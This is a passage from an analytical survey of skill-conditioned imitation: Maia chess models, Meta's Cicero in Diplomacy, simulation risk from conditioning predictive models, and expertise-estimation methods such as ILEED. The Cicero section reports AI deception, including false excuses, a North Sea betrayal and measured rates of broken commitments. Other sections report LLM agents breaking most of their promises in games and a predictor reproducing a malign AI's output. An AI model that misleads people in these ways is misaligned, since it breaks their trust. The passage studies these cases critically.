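Maia-2 is trained to predict moves accurately, and at a low rating the accurate prediction is often a blunder. A network that had lost the relevant facts would score the same as one that had kept them if both made the same moves, so training does not favor forgetting. This explanation does not require Maia-2 to intend to deceive anyone. Jiao and colleagues state that their experiments do not show deliberate concealment, or that language models work in the same way. The result also matters for teaching, because a simulated novice may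 make a novice's mistakes without being a model of what a novice knows.

### What else a rating brings along

A rating input stands for every difference between players of different ratings, not just strength. Allie also learned to predict thinking times and to resign. It resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the human had resigned and in 0.1 percent of those where the human had played on.

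Risk-taking is the trait with the most evidence. Chassy and Gobet (2020), in *Influence of Experts' Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations*, examined 73,341 tournament games by players rated 1600 to 2399. They measured risk by White's first move. They classed advancing the king's pawn two squares as the risky choice because it leads to fewer draws than the main alternatives (27 percent against 30 percent in a larger set of 1.5 million games), and so to more wins and more losses. The risky move's share fell from about 57 percent among amateurs (1600 to 1799) to about 52 percent among masters (2200 to 2399), although they had expected experts to take more risks.

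An ideal model that samples from its probabilities would therefore play the risky opening move about 5 percentage points less often when given a master's rating than when given an amateur's, whether or not its designer wanted more caution. If it always chose the most probable move, it would play the risky move every time at both ratings. The accuracy figures above could not show either pattern, because the test leaves out the opening moves.

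Five points is a small difference, and a first move is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk because many players choose it before the game. In *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul (2021) devised a way to calculate the riskiness of every move and applied it to more than a billion online games. They found that players' appetite for risk depends on the state of the game and on who the opponent is, and that the effect of the opponent differs between experts and novices. If so, a rating input would carry information about when players gamble and against whom, not just how cautious they are in general. Models such as Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive both players' ratings, so they have the inputs they would need to learn this pattern.

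Risk-taking also varies among players of similar strength. *Risk taking in adversarial situations* compares chess experts from 12 "civilizations", or broad cultural groups, over 667,617 games. The boldest group used the riskiest strategy about 35 percent more than the most conservative one, a much larger difference than between amateurs and masters. A rating input would also reflect some of this difference if bold groups made up a larger share of players at some ratings than at others.

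*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that in several very common positions the blunder rate stays about the same as ratings rise, and that in several others stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones. In the examples given, the player to move has a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, so a long-term plan cannot explain the error. A model that imitates players accurately would play worse in the positions where stronger players blunder more as its rating input went up. Asking for "the move of a 2000 player" is therefore slightly different from asking for the best move.

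### Skill that a model infers for itself

Language models usually aren't given a rating for the author, but the text itself contains evidence of the author's competence, which can help a model predict what comes next. In chess, even very crude methods can detect such evidence. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, trained a simple statistical model of move sequences for each of seven skill groups and assigned each new game to the group whose model fitted it best. Using the first eight moves by each side, this method identified the correct group 31.7 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing.

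Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for this kind of inference inside a network. Like Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, he trained a 50-million-parameter model on the written moves of Lichess games without giving it the players' ratings. He used 16 million games, then trained a linear probe on the model's internal state to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. The model had apparently learned to estimate skill because this helps predict the next move.

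To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's internal state over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted one average from the other. He could add the resulting "skill vector" to the model's internal state during play, or subtract it. Each version played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, which he rates at roughly 1300.

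| Starting position | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% wins | 69.6% wins | 72.3% wins |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% wins | 16.7% wins | 43.2% wins |

Adding the vector made little difference from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that the model was already playing about as well as it could there, because the games in its training data have an average rating of 1690, which is above its own ability. After 20 random moves, the vector raised the win rate by a factor of 2.6. Random moves look like the play of very weak players, so the model was probably imitating weak play, and the vector removed that part of its weakness. The rest may well reflect real difficulty with strange positions, since even with the vector the model won far less often than from the normal start.

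Maia-3 may do something similar in addition to reading the rating. Giving it the earlier positions in a game improved its predictions most for weak players, and Monroe and colleagues think this is probably because those positions provide information about the player.

An expert prompt, such as "Act as if you were a world-class programmer", is the everyday counterpart of the skill vector. It might help a language model that has been matching the level of a clumsy question, as the vector did after random moves, but Karvonen's normal games suggest it would help little if the model is already performing as well as it can. Tests of prompts that ask for a given level of proficiency have had mixed results. In the research that Jiao and colleagues review, how well a model matched the requested level varied with the model and the proficiency scale, and simulated novices sometimes kept an expert's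 reasoning. In chess, one can check the result against a rating, whereas naming a skill level in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model has adopted it. An expert prompt is also even vaguer than a rating, because it calls up whatever the training text associates with experts, which could include their confidence and jargon as well as their competence.

### Requests beyond the human range

Maia-3's formula accepts ratings up to 5000 and even higher. Human ratings end near 3000, so the strong vector never makes up much more than 60 percent of the mix in training, but it makes up all of the mix at 5000. The network still returns a move at that rating, but it was not trained on any games by players that strong, so there is no good reason to expect superhuman chess. Even within the range of its training data, Allie without search played well below 2500 when given 2500 as its input.

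The architecture can support engine-level play. Leela beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments using Chessformer networks, and Monroe and colleagues trained an even stronger network on games that Leela had played against itself. One could therefore add engine games to Maia-3's training data with ratings of 3500. A request for 3500 would then mean "play like an engine", and at some point on the rating scale the model would switch from imitating humans to imitating engines. Engines do not simply play like stronger humans. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the 1900 Maia network chose the same move as a neighbouring Maia network in 77 percent of positions, and the same move as their strongest version of Stockfish in 46 percent.

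*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) makes a similar argument about language models, with much more at stake. Suppose someone asks a model that predicts text very well for research better than any human could write. To predict what that research would contain, the model has to infer who might have written it. The most likely author may be an AI, and the request doesn't specify that AI's values. If that AI is hostile, an accurate prediction of its writing could be dangerous, even though the predictor itself has no hostile aims.

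Bayes' rule shows how quickly the inferred author can change as the requested quality rises. In an example with invented numbers, one document in 1,000 has an AI author. If 1 percent of human documents and half of AI documents reach the requested quality, the chance that the author is an AI is about 5 percent. If the standard rises until only one human document in 100,000 and one AI document in ten meet it, the chance becomes about 91 percent. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that asking for more always means conditioning on something less likely, which adds to what they call simulation risk, here the risk that the model predicts the output of a malign AI.

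One objection is that the argument describes an ideal reasoner, and a real network may not work that way. Raising Maia-3's rating from 3000 to 5000 moves its input further along a line, and no step in the calculation infers who the player might be. This objection is reasonable for models that take a rating as input, but it is weaker for language models. Karvonen's model inferred players' skill from their moves alone, and a far larger model trained on far more varied text could presumably infer more about an author than skill.

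Another reply is to change the request, either by asking for work that a capable human could have produced or by describing a setting in which an AI author is unlikely. Most of the strategies that Hubinger and colleagues discuss are ways to lower simulation risk. However, staying within the human range doesn't help a user who wants superhuman work.

Another option is to accept the risk and compare it with the alternative. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that conditioning on a good outcome can do much better than merely hoping for one, provided that the predictor assigns a probability well below 50 percent to a malign superintelligence already existing. An AI author also need not be malign. If the predictor's training data contain mostly well-behaved AI systems, it should predict a well-behaved author. But a request for quality alone does not favour well-behaved authors unless good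 behaviour and good work go together.

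## Cicero: player rating and honesty in Diplomacy

Chess players don't have to tell each other anything, so a chess rating is weak evidence of honesty. Diplomacy, by contrast, involves negotiation. Seven players, each controlling a European power in 1901, compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and anyone who gains 18 wins outright. Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations in which players can promise anything and no promise is binding. They then submit their moves simultaneously. Equally supported units block each other, so players usually need someone else's units to support an advance and must decide whom to believe.

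Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, was the first program to play Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes how a planner chooses the moves and a dialogue model writes the messages. The dialogue model began as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team then trained by behavioural cloning on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy. It predicts a player's next message from the board, recent moves, the player's conversations so far and a few other inputs.

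One of those inputs is the sender's rating. The team sorted players' Elo ratings into five groups of roughly equal size and gave the model the number of the sender's group. During play they set this number to 5, roughly the top 20 percent of players. Maia also conditions on a rating, but in finer steps.

Nobody reports how Cicero plays with the rating set to 1, so the benefit of this input is unknown. A high rating was not enough by itself. The team also built an agent that only imitated people's moves and messages, with the rating set high. Against six copies of Cicero, it averaged 4.5 percent of the points, while an equally strong player would average 14.3 percent. Imitation also made the move predictions easy to manipulate. In one position, the imitation model gave a 94 percent chance that England would send an army to Norway. When Russia sent a message thanking England for agreeing to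 send the army to Belgium, the model gave Belgium 85 percent, although England had never agreed to this. In human games, people who receive such thanks have usually made the agreement, so the model predicted the move from the thanks even without an agreement.

The top 5 percent of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. Cicero used a separate model to decide when to send a message. Its designers expected a model that imitated ordinary players to send too few, so they added hand-written rules to make Cicero start more conversations.

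### Labelling a lie with what it claims

The team handled honesty through another input to the dialogue model, called an intent, which lists the moves the sender and recipient are expected to make. To train the model, they needed an intent for every message in the data, and the obvious choice was the moves the two players went on to make.

Using players' real moves as labels would have taught the model to lie. Suppose 70 percent of players who are about to attack a neighbour first offer that neighbour help. A model trained on those labels would learn to offer help 70 percent of the time when it planned to attack. The labels therefore had to match what each message said, even when the message was false.

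To produce such labels, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an intent model, which predicts moves from conversations, on turns in which people seemed to have told the truth. They found these turns with a lie detector made from an earlier dialogue model. For each turn, the detector estimated how likely one player was to open the next turn by accusing another, with phrases such as "you lied to me last turn":

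lie score = max over pairs of players of Σ P(accusation | what was said, what happened)

The sum runs over a list of accusing phrases. The team removed the 5 percent of turns with the highest lie scores, thus filtering by predicted honesty instead of skill.

The intent model then labelled each message in the full dataset. Its input was the conversation up to that message, followed by two invented messages in which the players told each other "I've entered those orders." The label was a prediction of what the players would do if they meant what they had just said. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, a basic version of the intent model included the stated moves 77 percent of the time, and the final version did so 97 percent of the time. The last improvement, from 93 to 97 percent, came from restricting the training data to truthful turns.

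The dialogue model learned from all the messages, including the lies. But offers of support, whether false or sincere, were now labeled with the moves they offered, so the model learned to put a given plan into words. In play, the planner gave it the moves that Cicero planned to make at that moment. Cicero's honesty came from this input, since the dialogue model would presumably have described a false plan just as fluently.

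Cicero therefore controlled skill and honesty separately, with the rating selecting only for skill and the lie filter only for honesty. Setting the rating to 5 conditioned the model to write like players with that rating, while supplying the real plan conditioned what it said about the coming moves.

Diplomacy experts judged 93 percent of the model's messages in 126 test situations consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 percent for a version trained without intents. A further filter blocked messages that made the planned move seem less likely. In a test with only 20 contradictory messages, it caught 65 percent of them, but it also blocked 24 percent of the other messages.

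Another filter limited Cicero's candor, because a model that always describes its plan will also describe it to the player it is about to attack. When some of eight candidate messages seemed likely to leave Cicero much worse off than others, the program discarded the worst three. Cicero could then keep quiet about an attack without saying anything false.

### How a true message becomes a broken promise

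Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the deadline it played the latest one. Suppose Cicero, playing France, tells England that it plans to move its fleet out of the English Channel. Germany then offers to support an attack on England, and Cicero's new plan is to attack. The message to England was true when Cicero sent it, but unless Cicero writes again, England will prepare for the wrong move.

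The planner did give some weight to what Cicero had said. It chose the action with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 · log p(action | conversation)

where the score is a share of the points between 0 and 1, and p is an imitation model's estimate of how likely a person would be to take that action after that conversation. If people would keep a certain promise 100 times as often as they would break it in a given way, keeping it earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would then break the promise if doing so raised its expected share of the points by more than 1.4 percentage points. The average share is 14.3 percent, so this is a low price. Bakhtin and colleagues add that the planner did not consider how Cicero's messages might affect its relationships later in the game.

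Statements about later turns and remarks about anything other than moves had even less protection. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people filled in the intents for later turns. A promise about next year therefore reflected what people tend to plan rather than a decision Cicero had made. Intents did not cover remarks about anything other than moves. The team blocked about 100 words and phrases that often came up in invented remarks on topics such as Cicero's personal life, but no list of this kind can be complete.

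### Did Cicero deceive people?

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8 percent, more than double its opponents' 12.4 percent. It finished in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Meta waited until the research was over to tell the players that they had faced an AI.

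Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its plans. The team, answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might change its mind after a conversation but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game transcripts and reached the opposite conclusion. They call Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to, and said it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been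 on the phone with its girlfriend.

The girlfriend remark was plainly false, and a change of plan cannot excuse it. The North Sea case is harder to judge. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it had agreed on the invasion before it reassured England. But in these fast games a separate computer handled the conversation with each player, and its information about the other conversations could be slightly out of date. The promise to England may also have concerned a later turn, for which Cicero had no real plan. The transcripts do not include the plan behind each message, so they cannot show that Cicero planned the betrayal in advance.

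Part of the dispute is about definitions. *AI Deception* defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth, whether or not the system has intentions. By that standard, Cicero was deceptive if it regularly gained from promises that it later dropped, even if each message was true when Cicero sent it. But Park and colleagues go beyond their own definition when they say that Cicero never intended to keep a commitment. They also write that Meta trained Cicero on a truthful subset of the data, which is true only of the intent model. Their examples show that Cicero could mislead people but not how often it did.

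Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often players broke commitments and persuaded others to change their moves. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew they would face an AI. They entered their planned moves before each round of talks, marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked whether they suspected each message they received was a lie. A program then extracted promised and suggested moves from the messages and compared them with the moves players made. It counted a broken commitment when a player did not make a promised move, and a successful persuasion when a player dropped the original plan for a suggested move.

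| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke commitments about half as often as people did. But it wrote about twice as many messages, so each copy of Cicero broke roughly 1.3 commitments per game, compared with 1.4 for each person. These figures are rough because, in an accuracy check, about half of the messages the program flagged were false alarms, and it missed 29 percent of the real cases. The program also looked only for specific moves, so it did not count false offers of alliance, a common kind of lie among people.

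The players suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 percent of other people's. This is weak evidence against Cicero, since the players were poor at spotting lies. They reported telling one another 45 lies, of which the recipients identified five. They told Cicero 273 lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 0.6 and 3.7 percent. Dividing the first by the messages sent to people and the second by those sent to Cicero gives about 2 and 5 percent, a smaller but still clear gap. People usually worked out which players were AI, which may have made them more willing to lie to Cicero and harder for Cicero to persuade.

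Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. These wins are poor evidence that honesty is a good tactic, as Meta AI presents it, because talking seems to have contributed little to them. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, playing France instead of an average power added 2.8 supply centres. The most useful form of communication added only 0.2 more than sending random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Talking seems to have mattered somewhat more in Meta's own simulations, where a copy that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5 percent against six normal copies. Jonathan May, a co-author of the 2024 study, attributes Cicero's success to its knowledge of what moves to make (Lee 2024, in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*).

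### Do stronger players lie more?

The effect of a high rating input on a dialogue model's honesty depends on whether strong players lie more or less than weak ones. In Cicero, the intents should have removed most of this effect from statements about the current turn, but they could not remove it from talk of alliances, later turns or other players, where the model could still write like players in the top group.

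No available study settles how lying varies with skill among human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't compare lying by stronger and weaker players. They took their labelling method from Peskov and colleagues (2020), who collected about 17,000 labelled messages from Diplomacy games and used them to develop a lie detector. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) cites Peskov and colleagues as part of its support for the claim that skilled players learn to recognise offers that are too good to be true, while typical players struggle to do so. That claim is about detecting lies, and a player who is good at detecting lies could still seldom tell them.

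Diplomacy World's *How to Lie* warns that constant lying works only until opponents stop believing the liar. If so, strong players might lie rarely and at well-chosen moments. Reputation would matter less in Cicero's league, where players could not see one another's usernames during games. Wongkamjan and colleagues also mention top players who deliberately deceive others without ever saying anything untrue. Such players would look honest in a count of false statements, and a model that imitated them could mislead without lying.

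Tests of language models give no clear answer either. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had models play France against six copies of a weaker model, and used another language model to judge whether four of the tested models kept their promises. Kimi-K2 broke the most, 51.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, 35.2 percent. Their average game scores were almost the same, 40.6 and 39.5, and well above the other two models' 35.4 and 31.1. The promise count covers only four models and eight games each, so it only hints that models can play well while breaking promises at different rates. The percentages are much higher than those in the 2024 study partly because they are shares of promises, not of all messages.

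*When Agents Lie* (2026) finds that the same model can keep nearly all its commitments in one game and break nearly all of them in another. In the game Diners, groups of Llama agents broke their commitments in 98.4 percent of trials and groups of GPT agents in 96.7 percent. Although the two rates were nearly equal, the Llama agents earned 2.99 on average and the GPT agents 2.00. Even a reliable link between skill and lying in Diplomacy might therefore not hold in other games.

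Meta's team had a rating for each Diplomacy player and a lie score for each turn, so they could get a first answer on how honesty varies with rating by comparing the average lie score across the five rating groups. The comparison would have a serious weakness because the lie score predicts accusations. A player who lied without provoking complaints would count as honest, and the strongest players may be the best at that.

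## Inferring who is skilled when nobody has a rating

Game servers rate their players, but most recordings of people at work include no measure of skill. A laboratory that collects robot demonstrations from dozens of volunteers may know only who recorded each one. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can be enough. It introduced ILEED, a method that learns a policy and estimates each demonstrator's expertise at the same time, using only the situations, the actions and the demonstrators' identities.

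ILEED assumes that all the demonstrators are attempting the same good policy and differ only in how reliably they follow it. Reliability can vary with the situation, since someone may wash dishes well and vacuum badly. The model therefore gives each situation s a vector f(s), whose entries measure how much each of several skills matters there. It gives each demonstrator i a vector ω(i), whose entries measure how much of each skill that person has. Nobody names the skills in advance, because the model learns both vectors from the data. Multiplying the matching entries and adding them up gives a total, which the function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

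expertise(s, i) = σ(f(s) · ω(i)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If there are n possible actions, the model predicts what demonstrator i will do by mixing the shared policy with random choice:

p(action | s, i) = expertise · p(action | s) + (1 − expertise) / n

A demonstrator with expertise 1 follows the shared policy exactly, and one with expertise 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, lower expertise instead widens the spread of the actions. Training adjusts the policy and both sets of vectors together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Afterwards the designer keeps the shared policy and discards the noise. Plain behavioural cloning is the case where everyone's expertise is 1. Unlike weighting, ILEED doesn't need a skill score beforehand, because it learns how much of each person's behaviour to treat as noise.

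### Two demonstrators, three actions

In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, the good policy in one situation chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. One demonstrator, say Ann, follows it exactly, while another, Ben, chooses the same actions 40, 30 and 30 percent of the time. A clone trained on equal amounts of data from each learns to choose them 60, 20 and 20 percent of the time, the average of the two demonstrators.

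ILEED can do better because Ben's choices look like Ann's with random choices mixed in. If Ann has an expertise of 1 and Ben has 1/7, the model gives Ben's favourite action a probability of 1/7 × 0.8 + 6/7 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is correct. The roles can't be reversed, because adding random choices to Ben's behaviour only makes it more even, and Ann's is less even than his.

The good policy is still somewhat uncertain. If it took the first action every time, an expertise of 0.7 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben would fit their choices just as well. A single situation therefore shows only the ratio of their expertise, here seven to one.

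Other situations can remove the doubt. In the full example, Ben is the expert in a second situation, which requires a different skill, and both demonstrators act perfectly in a third, which requires both skills. Ann's total in the third situation is the sum of her totals in the other two. If her expertise in the first were only 0.7, it would not make up for her weakness in the second, and she would act badly in the third, which she does not. Beliaev and colleagues prove that enough overlap of this kind identifies the good policy, provided that the situation vectors are known and people err in the way the model assumes.

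### Tests on simulated and human demonstrators

The most striking results come from MiniGrid, a set of small simulated grid worlds, where Beliaev and colleagues created demonstrators by adding random actions to trained policies. In a world with obstacles, where only one demonstrator in ten was competent, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 and a clone earned 0.18. In another test, an agent had to get through three worlds in a row, and each of three demonstrators was expert in one world and almost entirely random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for a clone. Like the low-temperature chess vote among specialists, it combined the strengths of different demonstrators. However, the demonstrators made exactly the kind of random errors that the model assumes.

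Robomimic, a collection of robot demonstrations, is a harder test because people recorded part of it. Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations of steering a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. The dataset labels two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". The table gives success rates for ILEED and for a strong version of cloning with a memory of recent situations.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Cloning | ILEED |
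|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay | 100 | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better | 100 | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| All six | 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED is meant to sort strong demonstrators from weak ones, yet it gained most when both operators came from the same skill group and gained nothing when all six were mixed together. Some of the benefit may therefore come from allowing for noise in general rather than from identifying whose recordings are noisy. Each figure averages only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Filtering out weak operators could also hurt performance, since in the same table adding the two worst operators' recordings to those of the two best raised the clone's success from 66.0 to 73.3 percent.

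Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 percent on average and by up to 60 percent. The 21 seem to include ties, because the main MiniGrid and Robomimic results cover 23 settings, and ILEED was ahead in 13, tied in eight and behind in two.

The researchers also tested whether ILEED could rank chess players by skill. They divided players of Lichess king-and-pawn endgames into five groups by rating, then labeled each move with its player's group without giving the model the order of the groups. The estimated expertise rose in the correct order, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups were almost level. The learned policy was still very poor, losing an average of 3.3 pawns' worth of advantage per move, compared with 4.0 for behavioral cloning. The researchers gave each demonstrator a single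 expertise value for all situations, as they had on Robomimic, because letting it vary had not improved the results.

### Asking somebody to judge

Another approach is to have people judge some of the demonstrations. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) proposed giving part of the data confidence scores, each the probability that an action came from an optimal policy. They argue that people can judge a task they can't perform, just as a basketball fan can recognise good play without being able to play well.

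One of their two methods trains a classifier on the scored actions, uses it to score the others, and then weights every action by its score. The other method does not train this classifier, so it avoids the classifier's errors but learns more slowly. Both use adversarial imitation, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the learner is rewarded when the network fails to do so. The learner therefore has to practise in the environment, which ILEED does not require.

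In tests on simulated robots, a third of the data came from an optimal policy, and 20 percent of all the data had scores. Both methods did much better than adversarial imitation without scores, and in most tasks they came close to the optimal policy. In a further test, they still performed well with random errors in the scores. But Wu and colleagues generated the scores with a classifier, so the experiments do not show how well scores from real fans would work. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that confidence estimates made without any labels can drift towards poor behaviour when it dominates the data.

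A more recent method, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), needs almost no labels. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two policies, one good and one poor, in unknown proportions. It trains a classifier to predict who recorded each action. Suppose Ann takes 80 percent of her actions from policy G and Ben takes 20 percent of his. If only G produces a particular action, there is an 80 percent chance that Ann recorded it, so predicting who recorded an action also helps identify which policy produced it. The method alternates between scoring the actions and estimating the proportions, then trains an agent by reinforcement learning with the scores as its reward.

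Pan and colleagues tested the new method with six simulated demonstrators who followed the good policy between 10 and 90 percent of the time. On a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 6,085 points, compared with 1,428 for ILEED. The comparison favours the new method. The poor demonstrations came from a half-trained policy instead of the random actions ILEED assumes, and the new method could train in the simulator while ILEED learned only from recordings. Simulator training alone doesn't explain the gap, because adversarial imitation also used it and scored only 1,387. The researchers also set one of the new method's parameters to the true average share of good actions, which a real user would not know.

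Even when this method separates the two policies perfectly, it can mistake the poor one for the good one. In the example, calling G the poor policy and Ben the expert fits the data equally well. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five actions and reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong. Checking only one action worked about as well. ILEED needs no such check because it assumes bad behaviour is random, so it can tell skilled behaviour from unskilled.

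### A different goal looks like a lack of skill

The assumption fails when a demonstrator is skilled at something else. Suppose ten drivers regularly reach a junction with a motorway, a quiet road and a farm track. Nine want to arrive quickly, so they prefer the motorway. The tenth wants to avoid accidents and prefers the quiet road. Each driver takes their preferred road 90 percent of the time and each of the other two 5 percent of the time, so all ten are equally reliable at pursuing their own goals.

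ILEED fits the data best when the nine drivers' behaviour is the shared policy and the tenth driver's expertise is as close to zero as the formula allows. Any higher value would predict that she takes the motorway more often and the quiet road less often, which matches her choices even less well than random choice does. The model therefore treats her as picking roads at random, although she takes the quiet road 18 times as often as the motorway.

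A plain clone of all ten drivers would take the quiet road 13.5 percent of the time. ILEED's policy takes it 5 percent of the time, so estimating expertise removes more of the tenth driver's preference than averaging would. If nine drivers were careful and one was in a hurry, ILEED would assign no expertise to the hurried driver. With one driver of each kind, ILEED could fit the data equally well with either driver as the expert and the other as random.

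Letting expertise vary by situation would not solve the problem. The tenth driver would look skilled at junctions where the quickest road is also the safest and unskilled at the others, so her estimated expertise would reflect where the two goals agree. A driver who shared the others' goal but took an unusual, equally good route would also get a low score.

An inferred skill score therefore partly measures agreement with the majority. For a trait like honesty, this could be worse than having no score. If most of a sales team exaggerates, ILEED could treat an honest seller's claims as noise. This is a prediction from the formula, since Beliaev and colleagues tested only tasks with a known goal.

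### Why more data does not settle it

A better model of human error might seem to solve this, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general limit. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes:

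policy = planner(reward)

Their theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy, which proves the theorem. So even knowing what someone would do in every situation doesn't narrow down what they might want. The tenth driver may want safety and be good at achieving it, or want speed and be very bad at achieving it.

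Preferring simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. The tenth driver might want nothing and act from habit, want whatever she does at each moment and be perfect at getting it, or want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, and turning that behaviour into one of the absurd explanations takes only a few more lines of code.

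A preference for simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because adding one minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Pan and colleagues solve a similar problem by asking an expert.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the ambiguity with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she has probably reasoned from the cards that she is ahead. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she may have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand.

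Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations are near the minimum length, but they only argue, without proof, that the sensible one is longer. They point out that a full account of human bias would need many details, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree with one another, and with their own earlier judgments, about which choices are rational.

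The argument may also prove too much, because it could be used against physics. Someone could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that ignores the starting conditions and outputs everything that ever happens. The shortest version of that law would probably contain the real laws. Likewise, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain their real goals and ways of reasoning, even if they are part of an absurd explanation. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that simplicity is useless for understanding people, but it does not provide the rule that a skill-scoring algorithm needs for picking out which part of the program is the goal.

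### What each remedy has to assume

The easiest remedy is to fix the goal in advance. A chess rating measures success at winning, and a robot either places the nut on the rod or does not. A low score then means that the behaviour was poor for that goal, whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. Wu and colleagues' judges also assume a goal, because they have to know what good play looks like. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with short written comments on how far the task has progressed, whether an action is good and how to correct it. The method also needs a small set of expert demonstrations. Hand-designed rules produce the comments, so the designers have to understand the task well enough to write the rules. The method therefore suits parking a car better than deciding how much risk a driver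 should accept.

A designer who doesn't know the goal can instead make assumptions about the planner. A common one is noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often and err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann object that people also make systematic errors, which a designer using this model would mistake for preferences. They see promise in starting with a noisily rational planner and adapting it to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. This assumes that people are close enough to noisily rational for the adaptation to reach the correct planner.

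A person's errors can help a designer infer what they want, if the designer knows the bias behind them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so an observer can't tell from this choice which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the preferred reward, but the observer can learn from this only if they know the person is an optimist.

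Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, address the weakness in ILEED directly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, then trains a policy to pursue it. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator a separate reward bias ε(i) and precision β(i):

p(action | s, i) ∝ exp(β(i) · value of the action under reward r + ε(i))

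Here r is the shared reward, and the value includes expected future reward. A demonstrator with low precision acts almost at random, while one with a large bias may pursue a different goal very reliably. IRLEED can therefore represent the tenth driver as precise, with a bias towards safety. ILEED corresponds to the case where every bias is zero and the model does not account for how actions affect later situations.

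Beliaev and Pedarsani compared the two methods on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with three artificial demonstrators and no practice in the simulator. A score of 1 in the table equals the best demonstrator's result.

| Demonstrators' choices | Demonstrators' rewards | ILEED | IRLEED |
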